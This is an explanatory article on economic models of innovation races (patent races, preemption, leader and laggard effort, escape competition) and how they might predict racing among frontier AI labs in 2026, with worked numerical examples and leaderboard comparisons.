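# Innovation-race economics and the escape-competition effect as predictors of AI racing

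## What is an innovation race, and why apply the idea to AI labs?

An innovation race is a contest in which rivals spend on research and the reward depends on who succeeds first or who is ahead. Examples include two drug companies looking for the same molecule and two chip makers competing to sell the fastest processor. Economists have built mathematical models of these contests since the late 1970s, largely to find out whether competition speeds up research or slows it down. Some now apply the same tools to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

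AI development resembles an innovation race in some obvious ways. A few companies spend heavily on closely related technology, outsiders can follow much of their progress from one release to the next, and their leaders say openly that their pace depends on everyone else's. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get.

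### The parts of a race model

The racers are usually two firms, because the algebra gets much harder with three. Each firm chooses its effort, meaning how much it spends on research. More effort makes a firm faster on average, but the timing remains uncertain. Effort sets the firm's hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event may be a discovery or, in some models, a disaster.

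Suppose a firm's hazard rate of discovery is constant at *h* per year. The probability that it succeeds within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*ht*), and its average wait is 1/*h* years. With *h* = 0.5, the firm waits two years on average and has about a 39% chance of success in the first year. If a rival with a hazard rate of 0.25 joins the race, the combined rate is 0.75, so the first discovery by either firm comes after 16 months on average. The faster firm makes that discovery with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and the slower firm with probability one third.

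With a constant hazard rate, a firm that has searched for three years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that starts today, so neither can be ahead. A model can represent a lead only if it includes something that accumulates, and most models use a ladder of steps, each of which takes an uncertain amount of time. The gap is the distance between two rivals' technology, counted in steps or months. Rivals with a gap at or near zero are level (economists often say "neck-and-neck"); otherwise, one is the leader and the other the laggard. The laggard may benefit from spillover, which is progress it gets from the leader's work with little or no effort of its own, for example by reading the leader's papers or hiring its staff.

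Models of innovation races also differ in the prize. In the oldest models, the winner gets a patent and the loser gets nothing. In others, the race has no finish, and each firm earns ongoing profits that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. How much a firm earns while level with its rival depends on product-market competition, which is how far rivals with equally good products drive down each other's profits. In both kinds of model, a firm's incentive comes from the difference between what it earns if it succeeds and what it earns if it does not, so a huge prize may motivate a firm very little if it is already doing well.

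Finally, a model has to specify what each racer can observe, which can greatly affect the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology at the same constant speed, and each decides only when to stop permanently. Going further is profitable but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, rational firms never advance the technology past a certain threshold, provided the risk eventually outweighs the gain. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, it can be rational for both to continue until the disaster happens.

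### What an equilibrium is

Each racer's best effort depends on the efforts of the others, so it can't be worked out alone. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each racer, where no racer could do better by changing only its own plan. In a race with several steps, a plan sets how much the firm will spend in each possible position, such as level, one step behind or two steps ahead.

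The equilibrium yields predictions because any other set of plans gives at least one firm a reason to change, and so should not last. Once economists specify the costs, hazard rates and prizes, they can solve for the equilibrium rule. They can then shrink the gap between firms from two steps to one and see how each firm's spending changes.

The method assumes that racers understand their rivals' incentives about as well as their own, and it doesn't always predict a single outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk of disaster is small relative to the profit from further progress, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is large, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. At moderate levels of suspicion, stopping at once and racing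 to certain disaster can both be equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one the firms will end up in.

### From Schumpeter to the step-by-step models

Economists were debating whether market power helps innovation before they had models of innovation races. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), held that large firms with market power did much to drive technical progress, since they could pay for research and expect to keep the proceeds. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist also has less to gain from innovating than a newcomer does. Suppose a new product would bring its owner $15 million a year. A firm that already earns $10 million a year from the product it would replace gains only $5 million, while a newcomer gains the full $15 million. Arrow considered one inventor at a time, with no rivals pursuing the same invention.

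The patent-race models added rivals. In the models of Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), each firm chose its research investment once. Jennifer Reinganum (1982) let spending vary over time, but each firm still fixed its spending path in advance. In work by Fudenberg and three co-authors (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985 and 1987), firms could watch each other's progress and respond to it. Two ideas from this work recur throughout the later literature. Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would to stop a rival from acting first. The discouragement effect means that a racer invests less because it is behind or because catching up would bring little reward.

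Most of those races ended when one firm won. In 1997 Philippe Aghion, Harris and Vickers published a model in which two firms stay in the same industry indefinitely and the laggard must draw level before it can take the lead. With Peter Howitt, they built this step-by-step process into a model of economic growth in 2001. The escape-competition effect comes from that model. Fiercer product-market competition makes level rivals invest more in innovation because it lowers the profit of staying level.

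Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction, the process by which new products displace old ones. The award was based mainly on a model they published in 1992, in which outsiders do all the research and jump straight past the incumbent. The prize is therefore not evidence for or against the step-by-step models, which came later and make different assumptions about who can overtake whom.

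### The frontier labs in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind, lead the field. Their top models are within four points of each other on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge and is run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which put it five points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra's 57. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third on 18 November with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

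The order has changed often. In mid-July, six labs had a model above 50 on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z AI. Google was not among them, but by 28 October it was in first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

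| Date (2026) | First | Best model from another lab | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July (older index) | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | 1 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 1 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 1 |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | 3 |

These margins are rough. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 alone ranges from 35 to 58 depending on how much computing it may use on a task, and that a task costs ten times as much at the top setting as at the bottom. The margins also depend on which questions the index includes. When the company moved to the current version of its index in October, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer lets anyone download, or has said it will) grew from 3 points to 12, and much of that increase came from the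 change in the index.

Other measures rank the leading models somewhat differently. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, which fits the one-point margin above. A month later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points, or about four months, on its own index since January. At that rate, the leading labs would be weeks or a few months apart, though points on different indexes are not directly comparable.

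### Three events and three responses

The gap between leader and laggard can change in three ways. The laggard may draw level, as OpenAI nearly did in July, when Claude Fable 5's lead shrank from four points to one. This removes most of the leader's advantage but doesn't give a rival the lead. A rival may instead overtake, as Google did on 28 October, so that leader and laggard swap places and each has to decide what to do in its new position. Or the leader may extend its margin by taking another step before anyone has matched its last one. The roles then stay the same, but the laggard has further to go. A single release can combine these changes. When Claude Fable 5.2 appeared, Anthropic passed Google and opened a lead of about five points over Google's best model, far more than Google had held over Anthropic.

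The response also needs careful definition, because it could mean total research effort, the timing of releases or the care taken. Total research effort is what all the labs together spend on research, and it can rise even while one of them cuts back. Timing can change separately, because a lab with a finished model can release it early without spending more on research. Artificial Analysis counted four Google models in seven weeks that autumn. The last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, scored one point more on the index than Gemini 4 Carbon, which had taken first place three weeks earlier. That fast schedule may reflect more research, or the same research divided among more releases. Care is how thoroughly a lab tests a model and how much risk it accepts before going ahead, and it may fall when effort and timing have hardly changed. A lab that skips a month of testing to answer a rival changes its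 timing and its care, but not its research budget.

In some models of innovation races, one firm's breakthrough makes every firm race harder. In others, it leaves the loser so far behind that it gives up, or makes the winner so safe that it relaxes, and if both happen the race slows down. Results differ even among simple models. Loury and then Lee and Wilde studied almost the same contest, in which each firm sets its spending once and waits, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether a firm spends more when its rivals do, because they made different assumptions about how firms pay for research.

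## When does a rival's effort make a firm hurry?

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that firms pay for research once, at the start of the race. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) assumes instead that they keep paying for as long as the race lasts, and the two papers reach different conclusions for this reason.

In both contests, several firms pursue a single discovery, each buys a constant hazard rate, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Gilbert (2006) calls such discovery "memory-less" in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that the contest isn't strictly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. The model is still useful for working out how a firm responds to a rival's effort when neither has a lead.

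### Paying as the race goes on

In a simple version of Lee and Wilde's contest, a firm chooses a hazard rate *x* and pays *x*²/2 a year until somebody makes the discovery. Doubling its speed therefore quadruples its annual bill. The prize is *V*, the interest rate is *r*, and *a* is the rival's hazard rate, or the sum of the rivals' hazard rates if there are several. The firm's expected profit is

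(*xV* − *x*²/2) / (*r* + *x* + *a*)

The numerator is what the firm expects to gain per year while the race lasts, which is its chance of winning times the prize, minus the annual bill. The denominator turns that yearly figure into a total. A higher combined hazard rate, *x* + *a*, ends the race sooner, and a higher interest rate makes later gains worth less today. Profit is highest at

*x* = −(*r* + *a*) + √((*r* + *a*)² + 2(*r* + *a*)*V*)

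With *V* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, a lone firm chooses a hazard rate of about 0.36 and takes 2.8 years on average to make the discovery. If it has an identical rival, each firm chooses about 0.70, and the first discovery comes in less than nine months on average.

The prize is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the firm has before it wins. A firm that makes the discovery trades its place in the race for the prize, so it gains *V* minus the value of that place. (With this cost formula, the best *x* equals that gain.) The lone firm is sure to win eventually, so its place is already worth 0.64 and a discovery adds only 0.36. When a rival might take the prize, the firm's place is worth only 0.30 and a discovery adds 0.70, so the firm hurries because it loses more by delaying.

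At the two-firm equilibrium, if one firm raised its hazard rate by 0.1, the other's best reply would be to raise its own by only about 0.02. If two firms both started at the lone firm's rate of 0.36 and kept adjusting to each other, their rates would rise to 0.60, 0.68 and 0.69 before settling at 0.70. However fast its rivals become, a firm in this example never raises its rate above 1, because at that point another small increase would cost as much as the whole prize could repay.

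### Paying at the start

Now suppose that the firm pays the same *x*²/2 as a single sum at the start, as in Loury's model. Its expected profit becomes

*xV* / (*r* + *x* + *a*) − *x*²/2

The firm's best hazard rate *x* now rises with the rival's rate *a* only while *x* is greater than *r* + *a*. A lone firm chooses a rate of 0.40. If a rival appears and speeds up, the firm speeds up too, until the rival's rate reaches 0.4 and its own reaches 0.50. Beyond that point, more effort by the rival makes the firm slow down. The two-firm equilibrium lies just past this peak, with each firm slightly below 0.50, so a little more effort by one firm slightly reduces the other's. If the rival raised its rate to 2, the firm would cut its own to 0.35, whereas with running costs it would raise its rate to 0.83.

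The equilibrium can't lie on the rising part of the curve when there are two or more identical firms. The rivals' combined hazard rate *a* is then at least as large as the firm's own *x*, so *x* is less than *r* + *a*. Loury concluded from this that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows.

| Number of firms | Hazard rate of each, running cost | Average months to first discovery | Hazard rate of each, single payment | Average months to first discovery |
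|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 33 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.50 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 |

Even with a single payment, the first rival makes the firm in this example work harder, and effort per firm falls only when more rivals enter.

A firm's response to a faster rival depends on how it pays for speed. A faster rival raises the cost of delay, but it also shortens the race, so the firm gets less use out of its own speed. If the firm pays running costs, a shorter race also means fewer months of paying them. This saving exactly offsets the lost use, so the higher cost of delay makes the firm speed up. If the firm makes a single payment up front, it saves nothing when the race ends early. It still speeds up if the rival is slow, because the cost of delay matters more than the lost use. If the rival is about as fast as the firm, the firm holds back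 because the race is likely to end before the investment pays off.

The two models agree about the industry as a whole. Loury found that more competitors bring the first discovery forward on average, even though each spends less, provided that a small increase in one firm's spending leads to only small cuts by the others. So if individual firms trim their budgets as rivals arrive, the technology isn't necessarily advancing more slowly.

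Firms also spend more than is good for them jointly. If the two firms in the running-cost example could choose together, each would pick a hazard rate of 0.27 instead of 0.70, and its expected profit would rise from 0.30 to 0.36. Loury found that, with the number of firms fixed, each also invests more than is best for society because it ignores the losses it causes its rivals. Lee and Wilde overturned his result about the number of firms, but not this one.

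Real research budgets usually include both upfront and ongoing costs. Lee and Wilde added a fixed fee at the start, but a fee that is the same at every speed affects only whether a firm enters the race. A firm's response to a rival's effort depends on whether it can stop paying for its own speed once the race is over. An AI lab that rents computing power by the month can stop, while one that has signed contracts for years of capacity largely can't. A firm that pays everything in advance also can't adjust its spending if a rival speeds up halfway through. Loury's result therefore describes how a firm responds to the effort it expects from rivals when it commits its money, and doesn't cover reactions to news during the race.

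### Outbidding a newcomer

In these contests every firm starts from the same position and has the same amount to gain. An established firm also has existing profits to lose, which can give it a reason to preempt its rivals.

Gilbert explains the best-known case, which he and David Newbery published in 1982. A monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more is certain to get it, so the contest works like an auction. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 if it keeps the market to itself, and each firm earns 3 if the newcomer enters. The monopolist will spend up to 7 on the patent, because losing it would cost that much. The newcomer stands to earn only 3, so the monopolist can win by spending just over that.

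The incumbent outbids the newcomer whenever the monopoly profit is larger than the two duopoly profits combined. That is usually true, because two competing sellers tend to charge less than a monopolist would. The newcomer's interest may be the only reason the incumbent wants the patent, since a monopolist safe from entry might gain very little from the new technology.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. The bigger spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must be the only way into the market, the newcomer must be unable to sell the incumbent exclusive rights after winning, and the incumbent must be a monopolist. Gilbert cites work by Vickers (1985) in which the newcomer bids more when the market has several established firms and the innovation reduces production costs only slightly. An established firm would add only slightly to the profit it already earns, while the newcomer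 would gain nearly a whole firm's profit.

In 1983, Reinganum replaced the auction with a memoryless race, in which spending improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee success. She considered drastic innovations, which are so much better than the old technology that it no longer limits what the winner can charge. In an auction for a drastic innovation, the incumbent monopolist and the newcomer would bid the same, because the winner would become the new monopolist and the loser would earn nothing. In the uncertain race, the incumbent invests less than the newcomer, because it earns money from the old product until somebody makes the discovery, and success would replace that income. Arrow had made the same point about a single inventor.

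The running-cost example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose one of the firms has an old product that earns 0.05 a year until either firm makes the discovery. With no rival, it would choose a hazard rate of 0.23, while a firm with no old product would choose 0.36. Against a newcomer, it chooses 0.66 and the newcomer chooses 0.69. The rival removes most of the incumbent's reluctance because the old income will probably disappear soon whatever the incumbent does.

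Reinganum argued that the incumbent would also invest less in some non-drastic innovations, but the result does not hold for all of them. If the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the motive that Gilbert and Newbery identified can dominate even when discovery is uncertain. Gilbert mentions plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. Whether a threatened incumbent outspends its challenger therefore depends largely on how much the old product would still be worth if the challenger succeeded.

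### The rush to be first

Preemption can also change when a firm acts, even if the amount it spends is fixed. Suppose two firms can launch the same product, and the cost of launching falls every month. The first to launch would earn 10 in month 12, and 1 less for each month earlier. The second earns 6 no matter when the first launches. Neither firm will wait for month 12, because each would rather launch in month 11 and earn 9 than come second and earn 6. The same reasoning rules out months 11, 10 and 9, so the first launch comes in month 8, when launching first also earns 6 and neither firm gains by going earlier.

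*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) established that the threat of preemption makes the two firms' profits equal, a result economists call rent equalisation. The first mover acts so early that the extra cost cancels its whole advantage. In this model, a firm that launches well before its rival therefore earns no more than the rival does.

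Fudenberg and Tirole showed that this two-firm result does not extend to larger groups in general. They also found an exception with two firms when the gain from moving first is small enough. In that case, there is another equilibrium, better for both firms, in which they adopt the technology together at a late date.

### Holding back for fear of starting a race

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000 working paper; journal version 2002) applies this idea to research. Two firms can each pay a one-time sum to start a project, which then has a constant hazard rate of discovery. The first to make the discovery wins a patent. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably while the firms decide, so a firm that waits may avoid paying for something that turns out to be worth little. Without competition, a firm would therefore wait until the patent's value was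 well above the break-even level.

When one firm starts research, its rival has less to gain from starting too, because the first firm may already have the patent by the time the rival finds anything. That gives the rival a reason to stay out longer. But the same risk makes waiting less valuable, which pushes the rival to start sooner. A firm considering going first has to expect that its move may prompt its rival to start.

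Weeds' formulas give two quite different outcomes. Suppose a project costs 1, the hazard rate is 0.3, the interest rate is 0.1, and the patent's value has no trend but fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 30% a year. A lone firm would break even if it started when the patent was worth 1.33, but it does best to wait until the patent is worth 2.58. With two firms, one starts at 1.44 and the other at 3.26. Fear of preemption removes nearly all the value of waiting. When the first project begins, each firm expects a profit of about 0.02, roughly a quarter of what each could expect if both waited until the date that was best for them jointly.

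With a lower hazard rate of 0.05 and a higher fluctuation of 100% a year, a lone firm would wait until the patent was worth 20.6, while two rivals can both hold out until 27.4 and then start together, so competition delays the research. A firm that went first would gain little from its head start, because discovery is slow and the other firm would soon follow. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

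According to Weeds, joint delay is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, discovery is slower and interest rates are higher. The delay ends in a larger burst of research than cooperating firms would choose. They would start one project earlier and add the second later. In an earlier version of the paper, Weeds (1999) offers this as an explanation for sudden waves of research after stagnation, since one firm's start makes waiting less valuable for the others.

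This restraint is fragile because, even where both firms can wait, there is still an equilibrium in which one starts early. A firm may start early simply because it fears that the other is about to. Weeds follows Fudenberg and Tirole in assuming that firms will settle on the outcome that both prefer, but the model does not rule out the other equilibrium. Weeds also notes that spillover gives a firm another reason to wait, because it can learn from its rival's work. A shortage of skilled staff favours moving early, as does research that gets more productive with experience.

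In this model, firms may hold back during a quiet period because each expects the others to respond, so the quiet does not show that they lack interest in a technology or doubt that it will work. A single launch could then set off far more research than its size would suggest.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In Weeds' model, firms know when a rival has started and how likely it is to succeed. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models firms that make progress in secret. Two firms each improve their own version of an invention. Improvements arrive at random times, vary in size and add up. Each firm pays a running cost until one of them files for a patent and ends the contest. A firm that waits may end up with a better invention, but its rival may file first. Each firm knows how good its own version is, but it knows only that its rival has not filed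 yet.

In the equilibria that Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated, a firm files for a patent as soon as its invention exceeds a quality threshold that falls over time. As the contest goes on, the firm worries more that its rival is about to file, so it settles for a less impressive result. This growing worry can explain a modest patent late in the contest, which an outsider might mistake for a sign that research was running out of ideas.

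If the firms could see each other's progress, they would file sooner. When one firm is willing to file a weaker invention, its rival becomes willing to file one that is weaker still, and this continues until neither is willing to wait. Secrecy limits this process because neither firm can tell whether the other is close to filing. Secrecy may even benefit the firms. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention, competitors still file earlier than they would as a team sharing information and profits, but secrecy brings them closer to the team's schedule. Hopenhayn and Squintani also found that stronger patents can delay disclosure. A stronger patent raises both the value of today's invention and the reward for waiting to improve it, and the reward for waiting can grow more if research is expensive enough.

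These results concern when a firm reveals its work. A firm in this model can't respond to a rival by spending more, because its running cost is fixed and improvements arrive at the same average rate whatever the rival does. The model is therefore more relevant to AI labs' release dates than to their research budgets.

A firm may not know whether it has a rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models two potential competitors who become active at secret, random times. Each discovers its rival only when the rival moves and ends the contest. The pressure to move does not simply increase with time, and secrecy again tends to protect some of the profit that a rush to be first would destroy.

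Secrecy also makes the contest last longer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there firms stop to avoid a disaster, so a longer contest means that they take the technology further into danger. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where firms stop to claim a prize, the delay leads to a later but better patent. If Fudenberg and Koh's firms can detect a rival's stop quickly enough, they eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may still go past the threshold at which they would have stopped under perfect observation. Under some conditions on profits, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in noticing that a rival has stopped.

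*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a related delay in a model of AI firms. A firm deploys what it has developed internally only after a lag, and until then the work is invisible to rivals and produces no profits or risk. During the lag, a firm that is well ahead may look the same to rivals as one that is well behind, in which case they can't respond to its lead.

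## Who tries harder, the leader or the laggard?

In some economic models, a firm that has fallen behind works harder to catch up, while in others it decides that the race is no longer worth the money. Leaders also press on in some models and relax in others. The results depend mostly on how easily luck can change who is ahead and on how much each position is worth to the firm that holds it.

### Why a tiny lead can end a race

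Suppose a patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two, because two firms would split the chance of winning while each paid the full cost of research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes a model in which a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and a firm can only continue or quit for good. One firm starts slightly before the other. If both continued, the early starter would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival that never quit. From then on it would stay, and its rival, still expecting a loss, would leave. The rival can foresee this, so it quits at once.

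Economists call this outcome ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small amount. The argument uses backward induction, solving the race from its last stage back to its first. The late starter quits because it can never become the favourite, even though discovery is partly luck and its chances may be almost as good as the leader's.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes joint work with Christopher Harris on a race without luck. Two firms take turns to advance towards a finishing line, and each can go as far in one turn as it is willing to pay for. Unless the two are very close, one firm gives up at the outset and the other proceeds at the pace it would choose alone. A firm is effectively further ahead if it is nearer the finish, values the prize more, is better at research or discounts future income less. In a version where progress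 grows with the square root of spending and both firms face the same interest rate, a firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can win from up to twice as far from the finish.

If one firm only wants to keep the other from winning, as a monopolist guarding its market might, this race can stop. The challenger doesn't try because it knows the monopolist would beat it, and the monopolist then has no reason to try either.

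### How slow news and luck keep a laggard in

A laggard has a better chance if the leader can't see what it is doing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes such a race, which a small example can illustrate. A patent is worth 20. Each month a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or sprint two steps at a cost of 3. It learns its rival's move only at the end of the month. The first firm to cover the distance wins. If both arrive in the same month, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

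Suppose first that the firms are level with one step left. Both sprint, because a firm that took one step would lose to a firm that took two. Each has an even chance of winning the patent, so each firm's expected payoff is 10 − 3 = 7.

Now suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the leader were sure the laggard would quit, it would take the cheap single step, but then the laggard could sprint and force a coin toss. If the leader were certain to sprint, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have wasted money by sprinting. Both firms therefore randomize in equilibrium. The leader sprints with probability 70% and the laggard quits with probability 80%. The leader expects a profit of 17 and the laggard expects zero.

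A firm two steps behind quits, because being one step behind is worth nothing. Sprinting would cost it 3 and at best move it up to one step behind. The leader then finishes at the cheap pace.

The month in this example stands for the delay in learning about a rival. If news arrived daily, a step would be roughly what a firm covers in a day, and a lead of two days' work would drive the laggard out. As the delay shrinks towards zero, even the smallest lead makes the laggard quit. A larger prize lengthens both the part of the race over which level firms are willing to sprint and the part over which a firm one step behind will keep competing, but it doesn't help a firm two steps behind.

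Luck, like slow news, can keep a laggard in the race. In another race in the same paper, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can start on the one that earns the patent. A firm that started late may make the preliminary invention first and leapfrog its rival, so staying in may be worthwhile even though it wouldn't be profitable for both firms to race to the end.

### A two-step race, position by position

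The firms in these examples can only sprint, walk or quit. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro 1985) lets effort vary continuously. It splits Lee and Wilde's contest, in which firms pay running costs, into two equally difficult steps, and each firm always knows whether its rival has finished the first. Vickers solved a closely related race with up to three steps, in which a hazard rate of *x* costs *x*²/2 a year and the interest rate is zero. The table gives the hazard rates for a prize of 1.

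| Steps left for leader and laggard | Leader's hazard rate | Laggard's hazard rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

As in the earlier running-cost example, a firm's best hazard rate equals the value it would gain by finishing its next step. We can therefore solve the race backwards, starting where both firms have one step left. At that point each firm's position is worth 0.33, so winning the prize would add 0.67, and each firm chooses a hazard rate of 0.67.

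One stage earlier, the leader has one step left and the laggard has two. The leader's position is worth 0.62, because the laggard must finish one step before it can compete for the final one. Winning would add only 0.38. The laggard's position is worth 0.08, and drawing level would raise it to 0.33, a gain of 0.25.

If the laggard draws level, the value of the leader's position falls from 0.62 to 0.33. The leader now has much more to gain by winning, so it speeds up. The laggard speeds up too, because its next success would win the whole prize instead of only a place in a close contest. Each firm also speeds up further in response to the other.

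At the start of a two-step race, each firm's position is worth 0.26, and finishing a step would raise that to 0.62. Both firms choose an effort of 0.36, equal to that gain. When one firm completes a step, it raises its effort slightly while its rival cuts effort by nearly a third, so total effort falls from 0.72 to 0.63. The leader then has a 60% chance of making the next advance and about an 80% chance of winning the race.

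The leader works harder because it has more to gain from succeeding first. It gets 1 if it succeeds first and a position worth 0.33 if the laggard does, a difference of 0.67. The laggard gets 0.33 if it succeeds first and nothing if the leader does, a difference of only 0.33. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989, unpublished) gives a simple reason why level firms try hardest. A leader that can't get any further ahead is only defending and a laggard is only attacking, while a level firm has to do both.

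Grossman and Shapiro proved two of these patterns for a wide range of cost curves and interest rates. The leader always works harder than the laggard, and both work harder if the laggard draws level. They found no general rule for how effort changes after the first breakthrough. The new leader is closer to the prize, which encourages it to hurry, but its rival may slow down, which reduces the pressure. In their simulations, the leader usually sped up and the laggard never did. The laggard was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high and the prize was small. But they also constructed an example with only two possible speeds in which the laggard speeds up to match the leader.

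Their results also explain why rivals might not want to share research. If the leader licensed its first result to the laggard, both firms would be in the position where they compete hardest. Licensing can raise their joint profits because the laggard no longer has to repeat the leader's work, but this is less likely when the prize is large or faster research is cheap.

### Closing the gap or nearing the finish?

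In a two-step race, a laggard that draws level has also moved closer to the finish, and either change might explain the extra effort. Vickers' three-step race helps separate the two. When the laggard draws level with two steps left, the leader hasn't moved, yet the leader's hazard rate rises from 0.31 to 0.36. If the leader instead takes the next step and goes two ahead, it is only one step from the prize, but its hazard rate falls from 0.31 to 0.17 because its rival has almost no chance.

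Vickers also solved a tug-of-war model, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of steps ahead, so only the gap matters. If *E* is each firm's effort when the firms are level, the solution is as follows.

| Leader's margin | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Chance that the leader advances next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | *E* | *E* | 1/2 |
| 1 step | *E* | *E*/2 | 2/3 |
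| 2 steps | *E*/2 | *E*/8 | 4/5 |
| 3 steps | *E*/8 | *E*/64 | 8/9 |

Total effort drops by a quarter when one firm goes a step ahead, and again by more than half when it goes two steps ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) likewise found that the leader tries harder than the laggard and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In their model of a race with a fixed finishing line, Harris and Vickers needed extra conditions to reach the same result.

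Effort collapses at large gaps partly because the model has no interest rate. A firm that doesn't care when it gets the prize has no reason to hurry once its rival is far behind. With a positive interest rate, a leader would keep working even if it could not be overtaken, as a lone firm does in Lee and Wilde's contest.

### When the laggard works harder

All these races divide research into separate steps, and a firm's unfinished work on its current step counts for nothing. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, dropped that assumption. A firm's hazard rate of discovery is

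*h* = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*

where *u* is its current effort, *z* is the stock of knowledge it has built up, and *λ* and *γ* set how much each one counts. The stock grows with effort and may fade as staff leave or results go out of date. The exponent *ψ* determines whether each extra unit of knowledge helps less than the one before (*ψ* below 1), the same amount (*ψ* = 1) or more (*ψ* above 1).

Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory that grows cultures of bacteria. The cultures already in the incubator may produce the discovery even if no one starts new ones, so a firm with a full incubator can cut its spending and still have a good chance of winning. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. Because the leader has more knowledge, it cuts back further, and the laggard ends up spending more.

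The model has no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved it by computer for 1,458 combinations of assumptions and discarded a few that gave unreliable results. Wherever each unit of knowledge helped equally, the laggard outspent the leader. For a given total amount of knowledge, the two firms also spent most when it was unevenly divided and least when they were level, the opposite of the pattern in the step models.

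The laggard can try harder and still lose. In one simulation, the leader began with one and a half times the knowledge each firm would hold in the long run, and the laggard began with none. The laggard spent more throughout and narrowed the gap, but the leader still won about 72% of the time. The leader could relax because it lost little by doing so.

When extra knowledge became more and more useful, the older pattern partly returned, with total spending highest between level firms in 74% of cases. A laggard with little knowledge often spent less than the leader at first, then more once it had built up its own stock.

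How a firm responded to its rival's progress depended on its own knowledge, not directly on whether it was ahead or behind. A firm that had accumulated a lot of knowledge usually spent more as its rival advanced, since the race would probably end soon and it wouldn't have to keep up the expense for long. A firm with little knowledge cut its spending. A larger prize also made firms more likely to respond by spending more. In one example, firms cut their spending as a rival learned more, but when the prize was 100 times as large, they raised it.

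These results assume that knowledge and effort add together, so past work can produce a discovery without further spending. Doraszelski notes that if the two were multiplied, knowledge would be useless unless a firm kept working. The leader would then have more reason to spend and might pull away instead.

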